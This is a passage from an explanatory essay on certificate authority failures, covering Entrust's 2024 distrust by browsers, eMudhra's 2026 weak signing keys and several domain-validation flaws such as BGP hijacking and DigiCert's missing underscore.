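In *Entrust in trouble*, Ristić (2024) wrote that technical faults like these matter little if they happen once or twice and the CA handles them well. But Mozilla's *CA/Entrust Issues* (2024) lists 15 recent Entrust incidents and seven older ones. Seven of the 15 stem from the missing address or the same revision of the rules, so there were fewer than 15 separate faults. Others were independent. In one, 1,176 certificates lacked the marker that allows a website to use them. In another, 6,008 certificates did not match Entrust's own practice statement because someone had put a piece of text in the wrong place (Entrust, 2024).

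The older incidents did more damage to Entrust's case. In 2020 the company had signed certificates with a shorter hash than Mozilla required for that type of key. It first decided to let them expire, then gave in and revoked them. It promised Mozilla that it would never again decide against revoking, would plan to meet the deadlines and would test its certificates better. Later it issued 322 EV certificates with the wrong place names and again missed the revocation deadline, partly because customers had end-of-year freezes.

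When a contributor called for distrust of Entrust in spring 2024, Mozilla replied that it was not considering this and praised Entrust's responsiveness. By May its view had changed. Mozilla (2024) wrote that the incidents were relatively minor at first but that Entrust's response had made them much worse, and it asked Entrust for a full report by 7 June.

Entrust delivered its report on the due date, and it was poorly received. Mike Shaver, who had once overseen Mozilla's root program, complained that many of the promised actions could not be measured. One item read "Establish cross-functional change control board: Complete", with no explanation of what the board would decide. He compared the new promises with those of 2020 and found several nearly identical. He also pointed out that Entrust charged extra for automated issuance, although it had told Mozilla for years that it was encouraging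 customers to automate.

Shaver's sharpest criticism concerned an email to Entrust's customers. Entrust had posted a sample with the instructions blacked out, and a member of the public revealed that the missing part told customers to select "Revoke within 30 days". Entrust denied concealing anything and said that this was a standard setting in its software. Shaver did not think the instruction itself was very bad, but he found the attempt to hide it very concerning.

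On 21 June Entrust sent a second, much franker report. Entrust admitted that refusing to revoke had been wrong and that it had not kept all its promises from 2020, which it said only a few employees had known about. Ryan Hurst, another contributor, thought the report offered too little and came too late. Others noticed that Entrust had defended its position on another batch of certificates only two days earlier, and that it tended to give way when Google raised a point, even if Mozilla had already raised it. One suggested changes that outsiders could verify and that the report had not offered, such as cutting certificate lifetimes to 180 days and then to 90.

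Google announced its decision on 27 June, citing six years of compliance failures and unmet commitments, with no measurable progress. The Stack (2024) reproduced its list of complaints, with links to particular incidents for each. They included wilful violations, late and incomplete reports, and a habit of blaming others. Mozilla followed on 31 July. According to Candid.Technology's *Mozilla to stop trusting Entrust's TLS certificates* (2024), Mozilla acknowledged that Entrust had made an effort to engage with the problems in its second report, but did not find its commitments good enough. In its reply to Mozilla (2024), Entrust expressed disappointment and promised to continue its improvement plan.

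### How the cutoff works

Google used a cutoff date based on the logs. When Chrome receives a certificate that chains to one of nine Entrust roots, some under the AffirmTrust brand, it reads the SCTs inside. If the earliest is dated 11 November 2024 or before, the certificate works until it expires. Otherwise, Chrome shows a full-page warning. Google first set the date at 31 October, then moved it to match the release of Chrome 131.

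If a bank's certificate entered the logs on 1 November 2024 with the maximum lifetime of 398 days, Chrome would accept it until early December 2025.

Mozilla applies its 30 November cutoff to the certificate's start date, which a CA could backdate. SSLMate's *Entrust distrust more disruptive than intended* argues that this matters little for a CA that is not immediately dangerous. Browsers reject certificates with lifetimes of more than 398 days, so even a backdated one must expire within 398 days of the cutoff. The table uses the same calculation for each root program. Apple's date comes from Entrust, and Microsoft's is the April cutoff described earlier.

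| Root program | Accepts certificates issued up to | Last of them expires by about |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 11 November 2024 | 14 December 2025 |
| Apple | 15 November 2024 | 18 December 2025 |
| Mozilla | 30 November 2024 | 2 January 2026 |
| Microsoft | 16 April 2025 | 19 May 2026 |

Other software set its own dates, and Java's developers moved theirs to 12 November 2024 (Mullan, *Change Entrust TLS distrust date to November 12, 2024*). The programs also differed on which certificates they rejected. Google's action, of which Dickson (2024) gave CAs formal notice in *Upcoming change for Entrust CAs included in the Chrome Root Store*, covered only websites. Apple also rejected Entrust's email certificates and the certificates that let companies display their logos beside their emails, according to Sectigo's *Apple extends Entrust distrust to S/MIME and VMC* (2024).

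No site broke on the day of the cutoff, whereas Symantec's phased removal had made browsers reject certificates already in use. Entrust's customers did not have to act until their certificates expired, when they would have needed new ones anyway. These renewals were spread over about 13 months, so other CAs did not face a rush on one day. Companies that used Entrust certificates on internal networks could also override Chrome's rule by installing the root themselves.

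A cutoff on start dates forces a CA to stop issuing abruptly, so SSLMate would have preferred a limit on expiry dates. Entrust could then have kept selling certificates with ever shorter lifetimes until a fixed final day, and a customer who needed one in December 2024 would not have had to find another supplier immediately. An expiry limit would suit Chrome less well if its aim is to protect users from a CA whose new certificates they shouldn't rely on at all.

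### From issuer to reseller

Entrust kept selling website certificates through an agreement with SSL.com, a CA whose roots the browsers accepted, as Cloudflare's *Entrust distrust by major browsers* notes. Version 3.26 of Entrust's practice statement, dated 15 October 2024, added a policy for SSL.com, according to the history in Entrust (2025). Customers could still order from Entrust and get support there, while SSL.com issued the certificates, held the signing keys and answered to the root programs. Mozilla had allowed DarkMatter a similar role in 2019.

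By February 2025 Entrust had sold its public certificate business to Sectigo, formerly Comodo, whose roots browsers had kept after the 2011 break-in. Tim Callan, a Sectigo executive, had earlier questioned Entrust closely in Mozilla's bug tracker about its delays. His questions were fair, and other contributors asked much the same ones, but public oversight of CAs depends partly on people whose employers gain when a rival fails.

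### Chrome's test, and its use in 2025

Google justified the removal under its root program policy, which requires a CA's value to Chrome's users to exceed the risk of keeping it in the store. Google applied the same test on 30 May 2025 to Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary. Chrome 139 and later versions reject their certificates if the earliest SCT is dated after 31 July 2025. Some affected certificates carried the name of the Executive Yuan, Taiwan's cabinet, so the decision affected government websites as well as a company's customers.

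Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2025) added that if a CA broke the rules before its roots left the store, Chrome might remove them sooner or limit the names the CA could certify. That threat matters because a CA already due for removal has little other reason to follow the rules.

Google has not published a way to measure either side of the test. The risk corresponds roughly to p in the earlier formula, which Google has to infer from how a CA reports and corrects its mistakes. This inference is reasonable, since a company that takes three months to replace certificates after a minor fault may well need as long after a serious one, but the record so far supports it only weakly. DigiNotar had passed its audits before the worst break-in, and Comodo, which had broken an earlier promise, reported its own break-in promptly.

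The value side is even harder to judge. If value means the number of sites that would break without the CA, large CAs are nearly safe from removal and small ones are always at risk. If it means what users would lose once sites had moved to another CA, hardly any single CA has much value, because dozens of others sell the same thing. A cutoff by SCT date favours the second meaning, since existing sites keep working. The cutoff made removing Entrust much less disruptive than removing Symantec had been, and it probably makes further removals more likely.

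### Objections and replies

Critics can fairly call the test vague. Google's announcement about Entrust linked its complaints to public incident reports, but its 2025 announcement about Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock refers to "patterns of concerning behavior" and a "loss of integrity" without naming any incident. *Déjà Vu in the WebPKI* (2025), a post by Hurst on Unmitigated Risk, defends the 2025 decision by explaining what such phrases usually mean: a CA doesn't find the real causes of its mistakes, repeats them and breaks its promises to improve. The explanation fits Entrust well but is a weaker defence of the 2025 decision, because readers still have to search the bug tracker to learn which of these things the two CAs did.

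There is also no independent appeal. Dickson found Entrust's fault, questioned the company for Chrome and announced its removal. He told The Stack that Entrust might regain trust by showing genuine change, but Google would judge that too. The public record partly makes up for this. Entrust could answer every accusation in the open, and contributors with no connection to Google reached the same conclusion from the same documents, as did Mozilla. Google's announcement about Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock included no comparable public hearing, only the outcome.

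*Mozilla Entrust issues*, written before Google acted, accused Entrust of gross negligence but argued that its record did not yet require distrust and that root programs had milder measures available. Other CAs also missed revocation deadlines. Wilson counted 136 incidents at all CAs that were open at some time between 1 January and 20 May 2024, and 25 of them were delayed revocations. Mozilla's list for Entrust has only four reports devoted to delayed or refused revocation in that period. The best answer to these objections is that Entrust had openly refused to stop issuing faulty certificates and had made the same promises four years earlier, and few late revocations involve both. Entrust also could not easily argue that the deadlines were impossible to meet, since DigiCert revoked tens of thousands of certificates within days in July 2024.

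Some people made the opposite complaint. A contributor to *Distrust of Entrust by Google (2024)*, a discussion on the forum of the free CA Let's Encrypt, asked why Google had given 126 days' notice if Entrust was unfit to be trusted. The delay makes sense only because Google did not think Entrust's certificates were false. It expected them to stay mostly sound for a few more months and judged that customers needed that time to find another supplier.

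The customers had not broken the Forum's rules, but they had to move to certificates from another issuer. Most could do this by choosing another seller at the next renewal, or by staying with Entrust and receiving a certificate from SSL.com. Some had also contributed to the problem by agreeing to terms that allowed prompt revocation and then insisting that they could not cope with it.

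## eMudhra, 2026: signing keys anyone could compute, missed by two audits

The root programs dropped Entrust although nobody had shown that its certificates were unsafe. eMudhra, a much smaller Indian CA, posed an immediate danger. On 17 October 2026 a researcher using the name Wayne told the root programs that he had worked out the private keys of eight eMudhra intermediates from the public certificates alone. One of the keys was the number 4. Six could sign certificates for any website, and the other two for software publishers. Anyone could have done the same at any time since the spring of 2025.

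eMudhra is a listed company in Bengaluru whose main business is electronic signatures in India. It also sold website certificates abroad under the name emSign. That side of the company brought in about 1% of its revenue, according to Business Today's *eMudhra shares plunge 14%, take three day fall to 34%; here's why*.

### How the keys shrank

eMudhra published its full incident report on 10 November, and Mahadik (2026), in *eMudhra security incident*, summarises it. The company wanted to run new intermediates from sites in the United States and Europe, but supply problems had delayed the hardware. It felt it could not wait. New rules for intermediates would take effect on 15 June 2025, and it needed Sectigo to cross-sign its certificates before then. So on 30 April 2025 staff held a key ceremony at the company's existing data centre, planning to move the keys later.

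They generated the keys in HSMs made by Utimaco, and the keys were to end up in HSMs made by Crypto4A. Moving a key from one HSM to another means "wrapping" it: the first device encrypts the key, and the second decrypts it inside its own casing. eMudhra's engineers wrote a Python script to do this between the two makers' devices. They rehearsed the move during the ceremony, with the Utimaco device's FIPS-approved mode switched off. (FIPS is the American government's standard for such devices, and the mode limits a device to approved operations.)

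In the rehearsal, the script wrapped each key, unwrapped it, read the result from the ceremony computer's ordinary memory and made a new key from it. According to the report, as quoted by iTnews, a single line "truncated the private value to its leading byte" for the elliptic-curve keys, and a byte can hold only the values 0 to 255. Each of these keys now had two versions, the original and a truncated copy, with almost identical labels. Staff picked the copies when they prepared the certificate requests.

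ABP Live's *eMudhra Apologises For Weak Crypto Keys, Announces Independent Security Review* lists the eight values: 4, 56, 66, 115, 155, 156, 230 and 237. They look like ordinary random bytes, which fits the company's explanation. A zero would have left no valid public key to certify, and staff would probably have noticed the fault that day. The chance of a zero among eight random bytes was about 3%.

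According to eMudhra's report, the HSM generated proper random keys and the script then threw away nearly all of each one, so only keys the script handled are in doubt. Earlier accounts from Google and CERT-In, India's computer emergency team, attributed the weak keys to insufficient randomness, which would cast doubt on every key the same device had ever made.

The sources also disagree about how many keys the ceremony produced. Help Net Security's *eMudhra security blunder left trusted CA signing keys exposed to anyone* gives 24, citing Mozilla's first incident report. eMudhra's November report gives 16, made up of eight elliptic-curve pairs under its G3 root and eight RSA pairs (an older type of key) under its G2 root. Sixteen is the better figure because it comes from the company's finished investigation and includes a breakdown. The 24 may count the eight weak copies as separate keys,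 but that is a guess.

### Why at most 256 trials are enough

Elliptic-curve keys start from a public point G on a curve, together with a rule for adding two points to get a third. The private key is a whole number d. The public key is the point

Q = dG,

which means G added to itself d times. On P-384, the curve eMudhra used, d should be a random number between 1 and a limit just under 2^384, which has 116 digits. A computer gets from d to Q almost instantly, because it can double points instead of adding G one at a time. Nobody knows a practical way back from Q to d. The best general methods take about the square root of the number of possible keys, which here is 2^192, or roughly 6 × 10^57 steps.

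None of this protects a key below 256. An attacker copies Q from the certificate and computes G, 2G, 3G and so on until one matches Q. This takes at most 255 trials, since zero is not allowed, and only four for the key with the value 4. Scott Helme, a security researcher, recovered all eight keys on his laptop in less than a second. eMudhra said in October that the researcher had reverse-engineered the keys "possibly with AI-assisted techniques", which makes the job sound much harder than it was.

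A tiny private key works like any other in normal use. Its signatures verify, because the equation that browsers check holds for every value of d. Its public key also passes the standard elliptic-curve test, which checks only that Q is a point on the curve, as 4G is. Finding the fault required searching for small keys or comparing the key in the certificate with the one the HSM had first generated.

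### What could have caught it

The ceremony was the best opportunity to catch the mistake, but eMudhra admits that staff did neither check there and that either would have exposed it. Its co-founder, Kaushik Srinivasan, said in Financial Express' *eMudhra exits global certificate business after security lapse* (2026) that nobody reviewed the output afterwards. Witnesses at a ceremony mostly watch whether staff follow the planned procedure. A report on emSign's 2024 root ceremony says the company had appropriate procedures, followed its own policies and kept controls that gave "reasonable assurance". All of that could be true of a ceremony that produced a key anyone could compute.

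eMudhra also pointed out that the Baseline Requirements do not oblige a CA to test the strength of its own keys. That is a weak defence for a company that makes keys for a living, but it does suggest that other CAs may have skipped the test as well. Within minutes of Mozilla's public announcement, one reader of its mailing list asked whether other CAs might be vulnerable. There is some reassurance in how Wayne found the fault. He was running a check against the CCADB, which holds the intermediates of every CA in the main root stores, and the only bad keys he reported were eMudhra's.

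The weak intermediates then went through two annual WebTrust audits, and in its first public defence eMudhra said that its CAs had passed both. DigiNotar's auditors also missed the critical fault, but they would have had to attempt a break-in to find it. An auditor could have found eMudhra's weak keys with only the public certificates and a short program. Nobody wrote one, probably because people assume that a key made in an HSM is strong and the rules told auditors to look at other things. The Detailed Controls Report that Mozilla will require from 2027 would show which tests an auditor ran, but it would not have required this one.

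Apar Gupta, founder of the Indian digital-rights group Internet Freedom Foundation, asked in NDTV's *eMudhra Security Lapse Raises Questions Over Audits, Cybersecurity Oversight* what India's regulator had done with these audits. The regulator, the Controller of Certifying Authorities, receives eMudhra's reports every year, and Gupta wants it to tell the public what it reviewed.

Sectigo cross-signed all eight weak keys in May 2025, which put its own reputation behind them and gave it reason to check them closely. A certificate request is signed with the applicant's private key, which proves that the applicant holds the key but not that nobody else can compute it. Sectigo evidently did not test whether anyone else could. The cross-signatures made the later clean-up harder because each weak key now chained to Sectigo's roots as well as eMudhra's.

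The clearest warning came in mid-2025, when Rob Stradling reported in Bugzilla's *eMudhra: Invalid CRL signatures* that the signatures on six of the company's revocation lists did not verify. The lists belonged to the six website intermediates that turned out to have weak keys. A signature fails to verify when the key that made it doesn't match the key in the certificate. Each intermediate had two keys with nearly the same label, so eMudhra had probably signed the lists with the good keys while the certificates contained the weak ones. According to Gupta, the company then signed the lists again with the weak keys. The signatures now matched, and the bug was closed.

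If that is what happened, eMudhra had evidence that there were two keys where there should have been one, and it chose the wrong one. Outsiders deserve less of the blame, because a bad signature looked to them like an ordinary configuration mistake and the corrected lists passed every check that anyone usually makes.

The compliance system did catch a smaller problem, a late filing. In another 2025 bug report, *eMudhra*, naveen.ml disclosed on the company's behalf that a certificate from the April ceremony had reached the CCADB on 9 May, two days after the deadline.

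### Blocked within three hours

Mozilla received Wayne's report at 20:06 UTC on Saturday 17 October and finished blocking the intermediates in Firefox at 22:59, according to Jackson's *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates*. Wayne had signed the message "We have a problem here - Wayne" with each of the eight keys, so Mozilla could confirm the compromise using the public certificates. In 2011, Mozilla had relied on Comodo to say which certificates were bad, and Comodo was wrong at first.

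Google blocked the six website intermediates in Chrome the same day by public key, so the block also covered the copies that Sectigo had signed. eMudhra revoked its certificates within about 14 hours, Apple blocked them on 19 October and Microsoft on 20 October. Sectigo also revoked its cross-signatures, according to Biometric Update's *eMudhra cryptographic failure raises questions about digital identity trust*.

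The root programs warned other maintainers of root lists on 19 October and told the public a day later. Mozilla had regretted its silence over Comodo, but three days of silence were easier to justify here, because anyone told only that eMudhra's keys were weak could have recovered them. Several people found the keys for themselves anyway, and some said so in public. Mozilla therefore removed eMudhra's G3 root from its list on 20 October to protect other software that copies the list, although Firefox itself did not need the change. Google planned to remove the same root from Chrome on 27 October.

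Anyone could have computed the keys for more than 17 months before the block, but Certificate Transparency protected most web users. Chrome, Firefox, Edge and Safari would have rejected a certificate signed with one of the keys unless it came with SCTs, and getting those would have put it in the public logs. Google searched the logs for certificates from the six intermediates and found none from before its block. Unless the logs themselves misbehaved, nobody used the keys against people using those four browsers, which is a firmer finding than the DigiNotar investigators ever reached.

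It does not extend to programs that don't require SCTs, or to the two code-signing intermediates, since browsers require logging only for website certificates. A forged software signature would have left no entry in any log. India's IT ministry nevertheless said the effect on Indian websites and applications had been "very limited and for a very short interval". Hindustan Times' *Centre orders probe as Indian firm's key-making error leaves holes* rightly questioned how the ministry could know this, because an attack on an app that ignores the logs would not appear in any public record.

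### Software the blocks did not reach

Much of the software not covered by browser makers' blocklists relies on a plain file of root certificates. It accepts any valid chain that ends in one of those roots, and the file can't record that an intermediate is bad, so the only remedy is to delete the root.

Jackson therefore advised the keepers of such lists that they didn't need to act if their software reliably checks revocation and refuses to connect when it gets no answer. If it doesn't but can block these intermediates individually, they should do so at once. Otherwise they should consider removing the roots, as Mozilla had done, although he warned that some servers would become unreachable until their owners replaced their certificates.

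On the Mac, Apple's block of 19 October covered Safari, Mail and apps that use the company's networking code. Root.cz's *macOS už nedůvěřuje certifikátům eMudhra ani v příkazové řádce* explains that command-line tools such as curl and git, and the versions of Python, Ruby and Perl that developers run in the terminal, check certificates against a separate file. These tools still accepted the compromised intermediates after macOS 27.2 came out. Apple published instructions for editing the file by hand. Menow's *macOS 27.2.1* dates the proper fix, which removed five roots from the file, to 9 November, 23 days after Wayne's report. Apple added that some apps carry their own root lists, which neither measure changes, and told users to ask the developers of those apps.

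Such private copies are common. Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers, carries one, and so does certifi, a package that many Python programs use. After Mozilla changes its list, the maintainers of the copy must release a new version, the developers of each application must rebuild it with that version, and whoever runs the application must install the result. A container, which packages a program with the files it needs, often includes a root list too, and that list stays as it was when the container was built, even if the computer running it is updated.

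Maintainers responded quickly, and by about 21 October the disclosure site, *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), listed corrected versions of Ubuntu, Debian, Go, Node.js, certifi and many other products. FreeBSD and the JavaScript tool Bun were among the few still pending. The corrected versions protect only people who install them, and experts told Hindustan Times that routers, payment terminals and ageing software would be the hardest to fix because their owners seldom update them. Nobody knows how many devices still accept these eight intermediates.

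### The RSA keys, the customers and the exit

On 19 October eMudhra told Mozilla that the eight RSA intermediates from the same ceremony had taken a different path through the code and were unaffected. It revoked them on 7 November. The script had not shortened the RSA keys, but their secret parts had been in the ceremony computer's memory, outside an HSM. The real transfer, in July 2025, also went wrong. Staff could not load the keys into the new device through its standard interface, so they devised a custom method. eMudhra could not show that they had followed its own rules for handling keys. Nobody has suggested that anyone copied the keys. If eMudhra had examined the whole ceremony before assuring Mozilla, it would probably have revoked all 16 intermediates in October.

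eMudhra's November report lists 195 customer certificates, 130 of them from one of the revoked RSA intermediates. They covered universities, a county and eMudhra itself. The company says the compromised elliptic-curve intermediates had issued no customer certificates and only one of them ever went into service. Most of the disruption therefore came from the removal of the G3 root, which affected certificates from sound intermediates. eMudhra estimated that customers would have to replace about 30,000 certificates.

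Srinivasan told the Financial Express that the affected business served a single North American customer, which held those 30,000 certificates. That account must be incomplete, because people reported on Bugzilla that two Indian government sites, including the register of small businesses, no longer loaded, and Mozilla traced both reports to the eMudhra case.

On 22 October eMudhra (2026) announced that it would leave the global market for website certificates, citing its damaged reputation, the cost of compliance and competition from free CAs. It offered customers replacements from Sectigo, according to The Free Press Journal's *eMudhra Apologises After Weak Keys Expose Eight Certificate Authorities*, and promised to keep its revocation services running until the last certificate expired or was replaced. Its shares fell by about a third in three days. Unlike DigiNotar, the company survived,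 because website certificates bring in only 1% of its income and its main business runs on separate systems and is governed by Indian law, not by browser makers.

The root programs then had to decide about eMudhra's other roots, and accounts of their decisions differ. The Free Press Journal reported in October that Mozilla was not removing the older G1 root for the time being. By mid-November, iTnews had reported that Google and Mozilla would let the existing older certificates run until they expired. Both reports can be true if the two programs kept the roots but refused new certificates from them. The date for Apple comes from eMudhra, not from Apple.

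| Root program | Blocked the weak intermediates | Plan for the remaining roots, as iTnews reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Mozilla | 17 October | existing certificates run until they expire |
| Google | 17 October | existing certificates run until they expire |
| Apple | 19 October | end all trust on 30 November |
| Microsoft | 20 October | remove all ten roots from 16 November |

Microsoft had been the slowest of the four to act against WoSign and Entrust, but this time it planned the earliest and most complete removal. Under these plans, a site with an older eMudhra certificate could open in Chrome but fail in Microsoft's Edge on the same computer. eMudhra was due to stop issuing certificates from the G1 hierarchy at the end of 16 November (UTC), so the difference mattered little to new customers, but existing ones had only days to find a replacement.

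eMudhra hired the accounting firm KPMG to review the incident and expected the results by 4 December. On 1 December Srinivasan said that the work was still going on, in an interview that appears in Asianet Newsable's *eMudhra Hires KPMG to Assess Security Incident and Boost Controls*. He promised more automation in key generation and better checks, though eMudhra will no longer be generating keys for the public web. India's IT ministry has also set up a team to investigate.

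## Certificates issued on faulty proof of domain control, 2018 to 2025

Before a CA signs a certificate, it must check that the applicant controls the domain, a step called domain control validation. If an impostor passes, even a CA with honest staff and strong keys will sign a certificate that works as well as the owner's. The false certificates at Comodo and CrossCert came from people who bypassed this check. In the cases below, the CAs carried it out, but either an outsider could trick the CA or the CA's own software performed the check incorrectly.

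### What each proof relies on

The Baseline Requirements allow a number of methods, most of them variants of three.

- **DNS record.** The CA gives the applicant a random value to publish in the domain's DNS records, the public entries that tell computers where to find its servers. The CA then looks the value up. It relies on the answer coming from the domain's real name servers, and on nobody but the owner being able to add such a record.
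- **Web file.** The applicant puts the value in a file at an agreed address on the site, and the CA downloads it. The CA relies on its request reaching the real server.
- **Email.** The CA sends a code or link to an address that should belong to the owner, such as admin@ or postmaster@ the domain, or one listed in a contact record. It relies on the mail system and on whoever keeps the contact record.

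Small departures from a validation method can make it ineffective. WoSign, for example, accepted proof from any port on a server, including those above 50,000, which ordinary users of a shared machine can often open. Some older methods did not test control of the domain at all. Until August 2018, a CA could match the applicant's name against the domain's registration details or accept a letter of authorisation.

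All three methods are vulnerable to interception, because a new applicant usually has no earlier certificate or shared secret to prove its identity, so the CA has to check over the open internet. Birge-Lee, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Bamboozling certificate authorities with BGP*, call this ironic because certificates are meant to defeat interception.

### Stealing the route

The internet's many thousands of separately run networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce to their neighbours which blocks of addresses they can reach, and the neighbours mostly accept these announcements. If a network falsely announces a bank's addresses, some or all of the traffic meant for the bank goes to that network instead. An attacker can do this for a few minutes, apply for a certificate for the bank's domain, answer the CA's check from their own machine and then withdraw the announcement.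 The CA has followed its procedure correctly, and the bank may have noticed only a brief loss of traffic.

Birge-Lee and colleagues tested this attack on their own domains and addresses to avoid harming anyone. They applied to the largest CAs of the day (Let's Encrypt, GoDaddy, Comodo, Symantec and GlobalSign), and all five issued certificates. They then studied about 1.8 million certificates and concluded that an attacker could get a false one for the vast majority of domains. But that estimate depends on a model of how networks choose routes, and it assumes an attacker who controls a network, which few criminals do.

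An attacker can also hijack the route to a domain's name servers, so moving everyone to DNS checks would not have solved the problem. Signed DNS records (DNSSEC) would expose forged answers. But in *Using BGP to Acquire Bogus TLS Certificates*, a discussion on the Let's Encrypt forum, one participant pointed out that many of the domains most worth protecting don't use DNSSEC, and that the attacker chooses which method the CA will use. Securing one method therefore didn't protect an owner while the others stayed open, though owners can now publish a CAA record that limits which methods a CA may use.

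Thieves used the technique in February 2022 against KLAYswap, a South Korean cryptocurrency exchange. KLAYswap's pages loaded a script from a server belonging to Kakao, a messaging company. The thieves hijacked the route to that server, obtained a certificate for its name from the CA ZeroSSL, and served an altered script that redirected customers' transfers to the thieves. They took about $1.9 million within hours. Certificate Transparency could help investigators afterwards but was too slow to protect the customers.

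### Checking from several places

When two networks announce the same addresses, each of the others picks one of them, often the nearer. A false announcement may therefore divert traffic from a CA's data centre in Virginia but not from a computer in Frankfurt. A CA can guard against this with multi-perspective validation, which means repeating each check from several distant networks and refusing to sign if too many of the results disagree. This does little against an attacker who announces a smaller, more specific block of addresses, because networks prefer the more specific route and the false route can spread everywhere. Stopping that requires networks to filter false announcements, which is why Sun, Apostolaki and colleagues (2020), in *Securing Internet Applications from Routing Attacks*, argue for defences at both levels.

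Let's Encrypt began checking domain control from several places in 2020. In *How Effective is Multiple-Vantage-Point Domain Control Validation?*, Cimaszewski, Birge-Lee and colleagues (2023) estimated the share of potential attacking networks that could get a certificate for the median domain. It was 24% with a check from one place and 12% with Let's Encrypt's arrangement. They estimated that adding two more checking points and requiring all of them to agree would lower the share below 1%.

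Hollebeek (2018), in *BGP attacks on Validation*, recommended the original research to the Forum's CAs within days of its presentation, but the Forum took six years to make the defence compulsory. Its ballot SC-067 passed in August 2024. From 15 March 2025 CAs had to check from at least two remote locations, and from 15 September 2025 they had to refuse a certificate when too many results conflicted. The minimum rose to three locations in March 2026 and four in June, and reaches five on 15 December 2026. The rules allow one conflicting result so that a fault at one location doesn't block honest applicants, which makes them weaker than the unanimous rule assumed in the 99% estimate.

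Extra checking points help only if the network gives different answers in different places. They would not have prevented the failures at GlobalSign, SSL.com and DigiCert, where the CA queried the wrong server or misread a correct answer.

### The expired address behind .mobi

One source of contact addresses was WHOIS, a directory in which each top-level domain has a server that lists who registered its names. Programmers often write the servers' addresses into their software because there is no reliable automatic way to find the right server. The .mobi registry had moved its server from a name under dotmobiregistry.net to a new one and let the old domain expire in December 2023.

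watchTowr's *We Spent $20 To Achieve RCE* (2024) describes what happened when researchers at that security company bought the old domain. They were looking for a way to attack programs that read WHOIS answers, and they set up their own server on 30 August 2024 to see whether anything still used it. By 4 September more than 135,000 systems had sent it 2.5 million queries, some from government and military mail servers. A few days into the test they realised that CAs were among the users.

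They then began applying to GlobalSign for a certificate for microsoft.mobi. GlobalSign's system queried their server and offered whois@watchtowr.com as an address that could approve the request. They stopped there, so DigiCert's *End of Life for WHOIS based email DCV method* (2024) is wrong to say that the researchers obtained certificates, although nothing obvious would have prevented it. They also tried Entrust, which was using the correct server.

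According to Bonjean (2024), in *GlobalSign*, the company learned of the problem on 9 September, when Ars Technica emailed its press office for comment. It stopped issuing certificates for .mobi domains about five hours later and found no false ones. But when it compared its whole list of WHOIS servers with other sources, it found more that were out of date, and it revoked 264 certificates in 14 top-level domains because it could not rely on the checks behind them. GlobalSign considered itself lucky that the journalist had written, because the researchers had not. Before publishing, watchTowr had worked with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the Shadowserver Foundation, and together they made the old domain safe, but CAs also needed to be told.

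GlobalSign first corrected its list of WHOIS servers to match the one kept by IANA, the body that records who runs each top-level domain. But Böck (2024), in *IANA whois information*, queried every server on IANA's list and found that those for 17 top-level domains did not answer. GlobalSign concluded that IANA could not ensure that registries kept their entries current, and it switched off automated WHOIS checks.

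Google proposed a ballot to stop CAs from relying on WHOIS contacts, and GlobalSign supported it. The Forum adopted it that autumn, and the ban took full effect on 15 July 2025. The Forum has also voted to phase out the remaining email and telephone methods by March 2028.

### SSL.com and the wrong domain

In April 2025 a researcher found a fault in domain validation at SSL.com, the CA that had taken over issuing certificates for Entrust's customers. The fault involved a method that lets a domain owner publish a contact email address in the domain's DNS records. The CA emails that address, and a reply proves control of the domain whose records list the address, but not of the domain in the address itself.

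SSL.com's software wrongly treated a researcher's reply to a verification email as proof that he controlled the domain of his email address. He had published a DNS record on a test domain, with a contact address at aliyun.com, which belongs to the Chinese cloud company Alibaba. After he answered the email, SSL.com added aliyun.com to his list of verified domains, as Cyber Security News' *Hacker Tricked SSL.com To Get Certificate Issued for Alibaba Cloud Domain* explains. It then issued him certificates for aliyun.com and www.aliyun.com. Presumably, anyone with an aliyun.com mailbox could have done the same, and users of other public email providers could have obtained certificates for those providers' domains.

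SSL.com disabled the method and searched its records. SecurityWeek reported that the company found ten more faulty certificates and revoked them. According to TrackSSL's *Could SSL.com's Latest Vulnerability Lead to Browser Distrust*, SSL.com said that none of the ten was fraudulent and that the fault had also affected a second email method for a time in 2024.

This kind of error recurs. Sectigo once reported that a customer could order a certificate for a www address and prove control through a mailbox at that address, such as postmaster@www.example.com. Sectigo could then issue a certificate without proper validation, apparently because it treated the proof as valid for example.com too. A business partner found the fault.

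### DigiCert's missing underscore

DigiCert's error was harder to exploit than SSL.com's but affected thousands of times as many certificates. In one form of DNS check, the customer creates a name under the domain, consisting of an underscore followed by the random value (as in _abc123.example.com), and points it to DigiCert. In August 2019 DigiCert began splitting its validation software into separate services, and one path through the new system neither added the underscore nor checked for it.

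DigiCert (2024) said in a public notice that the underscore stops the random value from matching a real name by chance, and that the odds of such a match were "practically negligible". A contributor to Mozilla's bug tracker replied that the company had misunderstood its own mistake. Some services let any customer create a name under a shared domain, and they can protect themselves by refusing names that start with an underscore. If the random value has no underscore, that protection fails, and an attacker could ask DigiCert for a certificate for the whole shared domain, register the value as a name there, and pass the check. The contributor was right about those services, but the missing underscore made almost no difference for an ordinary company whose staff alone can edit its records.

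The fault lasted nearly five years, and DigiCert looked in the right place only after outsiders pressed it hard. Rowley gives an unusually candid timeline in *DigiCert*, the company's incident report. On 4 June 2024 an employee of the rival CA GlobalSign received a question from their company about this type of check. Two days later DigiCert's engineers, who were simplifying the system to prepare for multi-perspective validation, put an underscore before every random value, which repaired the fault without their knowing it existed. A researcher noticed the change and asked on 3 July whether older certificates needed revoking. DigiCert's staff kept asking for serial numbers, and they mainly spot-checked certificates issued after the repair, which were bound to pass. On 24 July the researcher replied that they'd had serial numbers all along and had been testing whether DigiCert would admit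 the problem. Engineers then reviewed the old code and found the fault within days.

Rowley, who led the compliance team, called himself "the ultimate root cause" and resigned. He also described a structural failure in which engineers never consulted the compliance staff about changes to validation. DigiCert stopped offering this form of record on 28 October 2025, according to its *Use the DNS CNAME DCV method*.

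### Twenty-four hours for 83,267 certificates

A CA has only 24 hours to revoke a certificate once it has evidence that it should not rely on the domain check, so the five-day deadline that Entrust missed did not apply here. DigiCert counted 83,267 affected certificates belonging to 6,807 customers. The count probably includes some sound certificates, because the system had not recorded which customers had added the underscore themselves.

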